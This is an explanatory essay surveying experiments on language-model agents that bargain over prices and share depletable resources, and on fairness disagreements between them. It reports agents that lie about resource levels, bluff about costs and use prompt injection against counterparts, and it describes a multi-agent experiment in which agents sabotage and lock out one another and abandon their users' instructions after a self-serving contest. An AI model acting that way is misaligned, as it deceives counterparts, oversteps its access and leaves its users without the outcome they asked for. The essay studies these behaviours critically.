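Weak models also made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, even though their instructions discouraged it, and then accepted prices above the retail price. These are old models, and such mistakes become much rarer in more capable ones. Relative skill may still affect the split, however, because one side will still be stronger than the other.

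### When the maker matters more than the size

The supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* separate the two effects of capability most clearly. A buyer who knows the state of demand negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. For comparison, the researchers computed a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and each side revises its beliefs correctly after every offer. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen), grouped into three tiers of capability.

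More capable models created more value. Leaving aside the cost of delay, top-tier models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible surplus, while bottom-tier models achieved 91.0%. Bottom-tier models signed contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top.

However, agents in every tier took about three rounds to agree, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium. At the experiment's discount rates, this delay destroyed 21–34% of the surplus. The researchers treat those rates as a stress test rather than a realistic estimate. Agents that exchange offers in seconds might lose very little.

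The share of the surplus each model won was less predictable. Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get more. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer won 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer won 35.2%. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between tiers could change the split by around 17 percentage points.

This pattern did not hold across companies. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers won on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, so Qwen models seem to bargain less hard as sellers. The top Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' top models. Google's top model kept 48% as a seller and won 67% as a buyer.

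This limits what we can learn from Project Deal, since Opus and Haiku come from the same company. A stronger model from the same family will probably get its owner a better price, but a stronger model from a different company might not. Both results also come from particular versions of the models, and a company could change how its model bargains in the next release. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale researchers have also run a large comparison of five leading models to find out which does best and why, but the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

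### Patience, instructions and leverage

In the supply-chain experiment, the agents' assigned patience affected the split more than their tier or maker did. The researchers gave each agent a discount factor, the measure of patience in Rubinstein's model, and announced it to both sides. The discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that came from factors the researchers deliberately varied. Capability, the buyer's private information and the right to make the first offer together accounted for the other 10%.

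An owner can give its agent a cost of delay that differs from the real one. For example, a company that needs parts by Friday can have its agent bargain as though it had all month. In the experiment, the other side knew the number and had no reason to doubt it, but in a real market it would have to rely on the agent's claim, and its own owner could misstate the cost of delay too.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions barely mattered. One difference is that a discount factor specifies which offers an agent should refuse, while "negotiate hard" does not. Another may be the skill of whoever writes the instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations in a round-robin tournament. Agents whose prompts emphasised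 warmth helped to create value by reaching deals more often. Agents whose prompts emphasised dominance won more for themselves within the deals they made, but the researchers found no significant effects of dominance on other outcomes.

Some tactics in the tournament have no real equivalent among human negotiators. MIT Sloan lists prompt injection, or hiding instructions to the other agent in an ordinary-looking message, among the strategies that can be highly effective. The tournament compared prompts rather than models, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model beats a weaker one, but it suggests that a determined owner can gain more from instructions than the volunteers in Project Deal did.

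Language models don't always use a good alternative to get a larger share, although in theory having one is the best way to do so. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, gave agents a house to trade that was worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. Human pairs typically settled at the midpoint of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled between $225,000 and $228,500. The researchers then gave one side or the other a stronger or weaker alternative and varied the time pressure. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the strong position, and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000 in both cases.

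Shah and colleagues go too far in concluding that better models do not negotiate better. Four small models from a single company, each playing against itself, are a poor test of that claim, and the larger comparisons suggest the opposite. A more modest lesson is that an owner with a good fallback should check that its agent makes use of it. If A's owner rents 20 more machines but A keeps accepting the same offers, the rent does not get A a better deal.

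### Does openness even things out?

If weaker agents lose partly because they misjudge what the other side would accept, telling both sides everything might help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested the effects of such disclosure in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), using ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In most of their experiments, copies of one model played every part, and each copy was told to gain as much as possible for itself.

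The researchers used three markets. In the first, two agents swapped goods. In the second, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item. The third was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. Each market had three versions, in which agents knew only their own values, also got a hint about the others' values, or saw everyone's exact values. The hint was which good the other agent preferred in the swapping market, whether any price would suit both sides in the haggling market, and the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost in the auction.

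For swaps and auctions, the score is the total gain as a percentage of the largest possible one, so it measures value creation. That would not be very informative for haggling, where any deal creates the whole surplus. There the researchers used a normalised Nash score. If the seller's cost is *c*, the buyer's value is *v* and the price is *p*, then:

score = 4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

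The two brackets in the numerator are the two sides' gains, and the Nash solution maximises their product. The rest of the formula scales the score so that an equal split gets 1. A 75–25 split gets 0.75, a 95–5 split gets 0.19 and a failure to agree gets zero. A low average can therefore mean lopsided deals or no deals, and readers need the agreement rate to tell which.

The table shows how scores changed when agents saw exact values instead of the hint.

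| Model | Swaps (% of possible gain) | Haggling (Nash score, six messages) | Auction (% of possible gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 → 90.8 | 0.71 → 0.83 | lower |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 → 88.4 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9 → 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | lower | higher | 94.6 → 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 → 85.6 | higher | 93.6 → 92.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4 → 62.1 |

More information can reduce the total gain, as in this example from one of the swapping markets, with the goods renamed. A has three chips and one disk, and B has one chip and three disks. A values a disk at 95 points and a chip at 5, while B values a chip at 55 and a disk at 45. If they swap three chips for three disks, they gain 300 points in total, which is the maximum, but A gets 270 of them and B gets 30. B would do better to offer one disk for the three chips. B then gains 120 points and A gains 80, so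 the total falls to 200.

B can tell whether A would accept such a bad rate only if it knows A's exact values. In markets where B had more scope for this kind of offer, GPT-6 Sol with those values made an average of 1.5 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain at the expense of the total, up from 0.63 when it had only the hint that A prefers disks. As a share of the maximum total, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5.

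A deal can lower the total without being less fair. In the example, one disk for three chips gives a more equal split than the swap that maximises the total. The Nash solution is two disks for three chips, which also falls short of the maximum total and gives A 175 points and B 75.

Full information helped the models that had been missing good swaps. With only the hint, Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72% of the possible gain and GPT-6 Luna 69%, so they had more room to improve when given exact values. Both sides of the trade gained when Claude Sonnet 5 had full information. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, there are far more possible swaps, and full information beat the hint for nine of the ten models. More information seems to create value when good deals are hard to find, but to encourage models to take more of the gain for themselves when good deals are easy to find.

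Conversation can partly make up for agents not being told each other's values. GPT-5.1 agents that initially knew only their own values gained another 30.6 percentage points of the possible total when they could exchange twelve messages instead of two. With full information, the extra messages added only 2.8 points.

#### Who makes the last offer

In the haggling market, full information often led to more deals but worse splits. Grok 4.7 reached a deal every time, up from 80%, but the average Nash score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Most of the surplus went to whichever agent started. With a limit of two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who started took 68.8% of the surplus with only the hint and 97.3% with full information. When they responded instead, their share fell from 27.4% with the hint to 0.4% with full information.

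What Erdogan and colleagues call a first-mover advantage may have more to do with the last offer. Every negotiation had an even limit on messages, and the final message could only accept or reject, so the agent that started could also make the last possible offer. In theory, an agent that knows exactly how little the other will accept can use that offer to take the whole surplus. GPT-5.1 appeared to exploit this. With a six-message limit and full information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, and in 13 of those the agent making it demanded more than it had before.

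Allowing more messages made the splits more even for several models. Under full information, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7's splits remained uneven even with six messages, as its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when they did not.

Giving exact information to the weaker side alone did not reliably help either. When there were two messages and the buyer went first, nine of the ten models did no better as sellers when only the seller had full information than they did with the hint. An agent that can't make a counteroffer gains little from knowing that an offer is stingy.

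Secrecy also destroys value, as one would expect from Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem on private information. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, eventually offered 26, but the seller rejected that too, giving up a profit of 3.6. Such a bluff is pointless when the seller's cost is disclosed. In markets where the surplus was small and easy to miss, full information raised the Nash score for every pair of different models.

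#### How full disclosure broke the auction

Results were worst in the auction. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If each knows only its own figure and its rough rank among the others, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller might ask 55, and they trade at the midpoint of 60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 50 because the seller could still profit, and the seller may ask 70 because the buyer would still gain. The bid is then below the ask, and because neither can revise its price, they don't trade. A and B face the same problem when they submit sealed demands that add up to more than 100 units.

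With full information, sellers running on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. The total gain fell for nine models, and it fell most where the margins were wide. In Claude Opus 5.5's auctions, it dropped from 94.6% of the possible gain to 64.1%. The prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and the total would have been above 99% of the maximum if every profitable pair had traded.

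Greater capability did not protect models from losses. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about 30 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model from the same company, lost less than two. Each agent's attempt to capture more was reasonable on its own, but together the attempts eliminated a third of the gains. The main runs used low reasoning effort, so models with more time to reason might anticipate this, but they would still have to guess how much the others would concede.

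Pairs of different models did no better than copies of the same model. Erdogan and colleagues tested every pairing of four of the models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5). In auctions, full information reduced the gains of all six pairs by 5–15 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that had benefited from full information in auctions against copies of itself, so testing a model only against its copies can be misleading. In the swapping market, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 together gained 11–24 points from full information, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nearly 10 when one side had more scope to exploit the other. These results measure each pair's combined performance, averaged over which model played which role, so they don't show whether the stronger model took more from the weaker one.

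#### Telling a mediator instead

In a further experiment with four of the models, another copy of the same model acted as mediator and was told to maximise the two agents' total gain. It proposed a single swap, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. When the agents bargained directly in the same markets, all four models did better with only the hint than with full information.

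When the mediator had only the hint or less, however, direct negotiation produced a higher total, because the agents could learn about each other by talking and the mediator could not. The experiment also changed the goal, the instructions and the procedure at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from withholding exact values from the agents.

A mediator that maximises the total may not divide it evenly. In the chip and disk market, it should propose trading three chips for three disks, which gives A 270 points and B 30. B gains by accepting, but it might have got 120 by bargaining for itself.

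## Do AI systems preserve a resource they share, or use it up?

So far the cluster has had 100 units free every night, no matter how much A and B used the night before. But many resources, such as fish stocks, grazing land and energy reserves, renew themselves only from what is left, so they shrink if their users take too much. Economists use the term *common-pool resource* for a supply that many can draw on and that runs out with overuse. Agents that share one have to limit their total use as well as divide it.

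Suppose A, B and two other systems, C and D, share an account of 120 computing credits. Every night the provider doubles the remaining credits, up to a cap of 120. If the four systems spend 60 credits a day, or 15 each, the other 60 double to 120 overnight, and they can continue this forever. The table shows how many credits they have each morning if each tries to spend slightly more.

| Each system spends | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total spent in 12 days |
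|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 a day | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 720 |
| 16 a day | 120 | 112 | 96 | 64 | 0 | 256 |
| 18 a day | 120 | 96 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 192 |

If each system takes one extra credit a day, the account runs out on the fourth day. It is 8 credits short on the second morning, 24 on the third and 56 on the fourth, because missing credits can't double.

Overspending can still benefit the system that does it. Suppose A spends 30 credits one day while the other three systems spend 15 each. That leaves 45, which double to 90. To get back to 120, the group must leave 60, so it can spend only 30 the next day, or 7.5 each. A has gained 15 credits and lost 7.5, while each of the others has lost 7.5. If *n* systems share the cut equally, A loses 30/*n* credits. It would break even with only one partner, but in a group of 64 it would lose less than half a credit, so the incentive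 to overspend grows with the size of the group.

Each day resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but the systems face it again the next day. If A overuses the resource, the others can cut back, overuse it too or punish A, so even a selfish system may do better by holding back. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that human communities can sustain shared resources with their own rules and monitoring. Whether AI systems can do the same has to be tested experimentally.

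### Early experiments with apples and fish

In DeepMind's 2017 Gathering game, two agents learned by trial and error to collect apples that grew back. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks, which could learn more complex strategies, fired more often. But in a companion game that rewarded hunting together, agents with larger networks cooperated more.

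*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a similar problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model fished a lake that held up to 100 tons, and whatever they left doubled each month. They could talk between catches. Two other versions replaced the fish, one with pasture and the other with clean river water. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for a full year in only 53% of runs, and eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never did. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

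Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. A hint helped a good deal. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the hint, which told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. It was based on a theory of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the hint also told the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly by doing the arithmetic for them.

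### When one agent can take the rest

All the agents in GovSim had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the others in SovSim, a simulation adapted from a laboratory experiment with human players. Four copies of a model share a stock of 120 units for up to twelve rounds. After the agents take their units each round, the remaining stock doubles, up to a cap of 120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the stock. The group therefore earns three times as much from a unit left in the stock as from a unit taken, but the agent that takes it earns slightly more that round than it would by leaving it. The agents can take up to 15 units each from a full stock and still have it refill completely, although the group would earn more if they took less.

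SovSim has four versions. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to 30 units each. In the second, one agent, the "boss", moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same 30-unit limit. In the third, a "king" also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the stock before the others choose, and can lie about it. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which the stock lasted all twelve rounds.

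| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 (fast mode) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

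Among the six OpenAI and Llama models in Borah's main comparison, the survival rate fell by an average of 53% with a boss and 77% with a king. Across all eleven models, it fell by an average of 35% and 73%. Equals nearly always preserved the stock, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved since GovSim. Among equals, GPT-4o survived in only 53% of GovSim runs but in every SovSim run, so SovSim must be easier. One likely reason is that SovSim rewards agents for what they leave.

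Two models preserved the stock in every run with an ordinary king (the strongest agent). GPT-4o's king took 15 to 20 units a round until the last round, when it took about 75, reasoning that there were no later rounds to save the stock for. Gemini-3.1-Flash's king held back in all but one round, leaving room for the weaker "peasants", which took more than an equal share in every round.

The kings that emptied the stock could have earned more by preserving it. If the three peasants take 12 units each, as GPT-4o's did, 84 are left. A king that takes all 84 earns 28 and ends the game. If it takes 24, the stock recovers fully and the king earns 23, which it can repeat every round for a total of 276 over twelve rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and the stock lasted a single round. Yet GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 of Borah's test questions about sustainable amounts correctly,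 so it could do the arithmetic. All six models in the main comparison also chose the sustainable strategy in at least 92% of questions about long-run earnings. GovSim's explanation, that models can't foresee the consequences, therefore doesn't seem to cover these failures.

The weaker agents' behavior also depended on whether they were workers under a boss or peasants under a king. GPT-5's workers took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 8% of cases, compared with 64% for its peasants. The peasants often reasoned that restraint was pointless if the king could take whatever they left. This resembles the first-strike problem, in which each side grabs early because it expects the other to.

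Limiting the strongest agent's power to empty the stock helped everyone, apparently including that agent. With GPT-5, a whole group under a king, which had that power, earned 185 in total, less than the 235 earned by the average member of a group under a boss.

GPT-5's boss and workers preserved the stock but shared it unequally. The boss took about 30 units in every round, and each worker took about 9. The stock survived because the workers took little enough to allow for the boss's larger share.

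When kings could lie, they announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. Borah had told them that the announcement need not be true, so this shows only that they were willing to lie when the rules allowed it. Lying did not measurably shorten the life of the stock, but it moved more of the earnings to the king. Accurate information may help preserve a resource. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found that agents in a war game used up a shared environment more slowly when they knew how much of it remained, even though the researchers had misled them into thinking it could grow back.

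Borah's boss limit works by removing an option, and asking agents to behave may work less well. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a small supply of cheap GPU time. Agents could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue, and two of them could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited or couldn't finish their jobs. Across their experiments on competing agents, they found that warnings and instructions to be fair were often not enough when agents still gained from exploiting the rules.

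SovSim is good evidence about power but not about unequal capability, because every agent in a group, king or peasant, runs on the same model. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved much the same when Borah used neutral labels instead. The small number of runs is a bigger concern. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and several produced identical results in all five runs, so a result of "five out of five" may be little more evidence than a single run.

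### Draining a reserve they will need later

Agents with equal power don't always show restraint either, especially when there isn't enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model run households that generate electricity by day and share an energy reserve at night. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. They told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for the whole group. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took.

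Together the four households needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full and not at all when it was empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only how fast it refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew 11 kWh or more per round, but ran it down below half full when it could renew at most 10 kWh. When the maximum was 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs ended with the reserve effectively empty. The households then had to buy electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of these purchases came in the second half of the runs.

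Avoiding this required only a small sacrifice. At the highest level of scarcity, the group was short by about 1.8 kWh a night, which is less than half a kWh per household, when each household's nightly demand was 10 kWh. Households could make up the difference by switching off some appliances or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers calculated what purely self-interested households would do, using a discount factor like the one in Rubinstein's bargaining model. Households that valued each round at 95% of the one before would have preserved the reserve, while those that valued it at 90% would have drained it. The language models' results resembled those of households that valued each round at 90% to 92% of the one before. Impatience could explain this pattern, but so could misunderstanding how the reserve refilled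 or failing to coordinate.

The runs lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. Closing the gap for all 24 rounds would have meant going without about 44 kWh in total, while the groups that drained the reserve bought only 17 to 40 kWh from the grid on average. Those groups may not have lost much by the time the runs stopped, but their losses would have grown in a longer run, because an empty reserve does not refill unless the households put energy back.

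### Why large groups do worse

The credit account suggested that overuse should be more tempting in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this by having models write strategies in advance, which then ran as ordinary programs. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each of three games. The first was a common-pool problem in which one round of greed by every agent destroyed the stock. In the second, agents paid into a shared fund. In the third, they had to make enough contributions together to prevent a disaster.

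Willis and colleagues then simulated a market in which 512 users chose a model and an attitude, and mostly copied the users who earned more. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the users achieved at the end of the simulation, in the February 2026 version of the study.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 20% | 12% |
| Preventing a disaster | 52% | 20% |
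| Common pool | 73% | 5% |

In groups of 64, exploitative strategies won every simulation of every game. In groups of four, collective strategies won all 100 simulations of the common-pool game but none of the simulations of the other games. Chance partly explains the difference. If half of all users choose restraint, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of restrained agents, and these groups earn so much more that others copy them. This practically never happens in groups of 64, so nearly every restrained agent shares its group with exploitative ones.

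Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both the best and the worst strategies for the group. When all the agents used its collective strategies, these were the only ones to get the most out of the common pool at every group size. Its exploitative strategies were the most successful with users, winning nearly every simulation with groups of 64. A company that sold the model could therefore gain customers from behaviour that left them all worse off.

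The result depends on users being able to see who earns more and switch freely. It also depends on the instructions, because the researchers asked for exploitation in half of the strategies. But owners may well ask for something similar, and an owner can switch to a greedier agent without wishing anyone harm.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Willis and colleagues found that several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than simpler models in the common-pool game unless most of the group was instructed to act collectively. The main evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That paper used a *public-goods game*, in which agents contribute to a shared fund instead of taking from a shared stock.

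Seven copies of a model each got 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and could contribute them to a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally. If all seven use the same fund, each token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it, so each agent does best by contributing nothing and still taking its share, which is called free-riding. Each round, the agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

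The four ordinary models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens a round. The reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini giving 5.4 tokens, o1-preview 9.2, and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. People averaged 18.3 in the earlier experiment on which the game was based.

However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning caused free-riding, we would expect contributions to fall. But its high-effort agents earned only 37 tokens a round, the least of any model and less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Spending on punishment is probably the reason, since contributing to the fund can't reduce the group's total.

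Other studies don't show a consistent effect of reasoning either. In the shared-fund game used by Willis and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 got good results for the group even when every strategy was meant to be exploitative. In the energy study, more reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% of the level at which the reserve refilled fastest, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. Of the two reasoning models in SovSim, o3 did better than most models under a king, while o4-mini did the worst of any model when the agents were equals.

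One explanation is that reasoning helps a model pursue its goal more effectively but doesn't determine the goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not tell the agents what to aim for. If it thinks for longer, a model that treats the game as a test of how much it can earn will find free-riding sooner, while one that cares about the group might find better ways to help it. The reasoning models in the public-goods study are also old now, so the original gap may not hold for current ones.

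### Three agents, one server

In the games described so far, restraint would have benefited everyone in the long run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which only one agent could do what its instructions required. Three copies of a Claude model shared a server, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others were there. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

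With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, the most successful model, 98% ended in a truce.

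That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out, and the truce came only after it had undone the lockout. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action more quickly. The truces still matter because they usually left the decision open. In many of them, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene.

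In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest in which each would build its version and the one that performed best would stay on the server. The agent working in the programming language Rust proposed objective measures that it expected Rust to win on. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen choosing measures that favored it. The Rust version won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions.

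Bargaining theory helps explain both this contest's appeal and its flaw. The agents could not split the server because it could hold only one version. The contest, like the random draw Powell suggested for such cases, spared them the damage of a fight, and the losers kept their word even though they could have gone back to sabotage. But the winner had largely set the odds, whereas a fair draw would have given each agent one chance in three.

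The two losing users also never agreed to a contest. They may have wanted their languages for reasons unrelated to speed, such as what their staff could maintain. An agent that ends a conflict by giving up its user's goal leaves that user worse off, and the agents would have avoided this by asking the three users.

Agents can also avoid conflict by dividing the resource into separate parts. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game in one shared codebase. The agents shared a goal, so this was closer to pure coordination. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents changed the same files, then abandoned many of their changes when those changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files, which prevented clashes but meant they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

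### Does greater capability help?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models cooperate better than older ones. On Anthropic's server, the newest models were the best at ending a conflict. In the games run by Willis and colleagues, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones when their instructions favoured individual gain. In SovSim, GPT-5 emptied the stock in every run with a king, while the older GPT-4o never did unless the king could lie.

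These findings may conflict partly because the situations differed. The agents on the server could leave each other messages, while those in the energy and large-group studies could not communicate. Conversation also reduced overuse in GovSim. The instructions differed too, since nobody told the server agents to exploit the others. More capable models seem better at both finding a truce and exploiting others, and which they do depends on their instructions and what the rules reward. The two DeepMind games showed a similar pattern in 2017.

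Nearly all of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiments mostly leave out the most important case here, a group of models with different capabilities. When GPT-4o peasants held back, their king was also GPT-4o and held back too. If GPT-4o-mini were the king, the stock would probably last one round, however restrained the peasants were. Anthropic found elsewhere that copies tend to make the same choices, which could make both restraint and overuse look more uniform than they would be in a mixed group. Willis and colleagues did mix models, but only as fixed programs that could not talk or change their approach. The price negotiations showed that a stronger model often gets more from a weaker one, but these experiments don't show whether it would also take more from a shared stock.

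Until the last round of a game, a system that holds back only because more rounds remain behaves just like one that cares about the others. GPT-4o's king took about 75 units as soon as taking more could no longer hurt it. Real agents may not know when their dealings will end, which should encourage restraint, but their owners can also replace them or leave the market at any time. Twelve rounds are too few for a group to develop the monitoring and penalties that Ostrom studied, and most of the experiments gave agents no way to do so.

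A far more capable future system might be able to take as much of the resource as it wanted. It would presumably understand that a stock which keeps doubling is worth more than one big harvest, so it would have a selfish reason to preserve the stock for as long as it expected to need it, but this would not be a reason to share. If it could also keep the others out, it could take all 60 renewable units every round and leave them nothing, without depleting the stock.

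## What happens when the systems disagree about what is fair?

A and B could fail to reach a deal even if neither wants to get the better of the other and each will accept any division of the cluster it considers fair. In the earlier example where A used computing time more productively, A might follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and ask for a 71–29 split, while B follows the Nash rule and asks for 60–40. Each then considers the other's demand 11 units too high, and if neither concedes, the cluster goes unused that night.

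### Why well-meaning systems can have different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, 2021). It arises when developers train systems separately, on different principles for choosing among deals that would benefit everyone.

If A and B were in identical positions, any impartial rule would treat them alike. It would split the units equally, or toss a fair coin for something indivisible. When their positions differ, impartial rules can give different results. In one of Stastny and colleagues' examples, two agents choose between two joint plans and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first plan gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first plan is best under a rule that maximises the total, and the second is best under a rule that helps the worse-off agent.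 Under the Nash rule, the agents toss a coin between the two plans, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

Impartiality does rule out some claims. If one plan paid two agents 15 and 10, and another paid them 1 and 11, the second agent would prefer the second plan. No impartial rule would select it, because it has a lower total, a wider gap and a worse result for whoever gets least. So an agent can sometimes tell a greedy claim from a principled one, but only when the greedy claim is fairly extreme.

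Language models have fairness standards that their developers may not have chosen. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked models to judge divisions in which they had a share. The models were stricter than people and had a stronger preference for divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably closer to human judgements. The models' criteria also depended on how the researchers framed the question and what information they gave. Two copies of one model might therefore apply different standards if their owners briefed them differently.

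Telling an agent which standard of fairness to use may not resolve the disagreement. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents negotiated over an allocation, and the researchers assigned one of them an ethical framework. Agents told to maximise total benefit scored 5.17 for total benefit, while those told to prioritise the worst off scored higher, at 5.54. The researchers suspect that the other agent, which had no assigned framework, tended to favour the worst off anyway. They say the agents didn't fully converge because of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. That seems too strong, because the theorem doesn't stop two particular negotiators from agreeing.

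### Always giving way, or never

In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter provides $10, one player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The online reference page *Ultimatum Game* explains why two simple policies fail. A responder that accepts any positive amount will get an offer of $1 from a proposer that can predict this. A responder that refuses anything below what it considers fair avoids that problem, but if it thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks $4.99 is, both get nothing.

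People do something in between. The table uses acceptance rates from one study that the page cites, and the last column multiplies each rate by what the proposer keeps.

| Offer to the responder | Responders who accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

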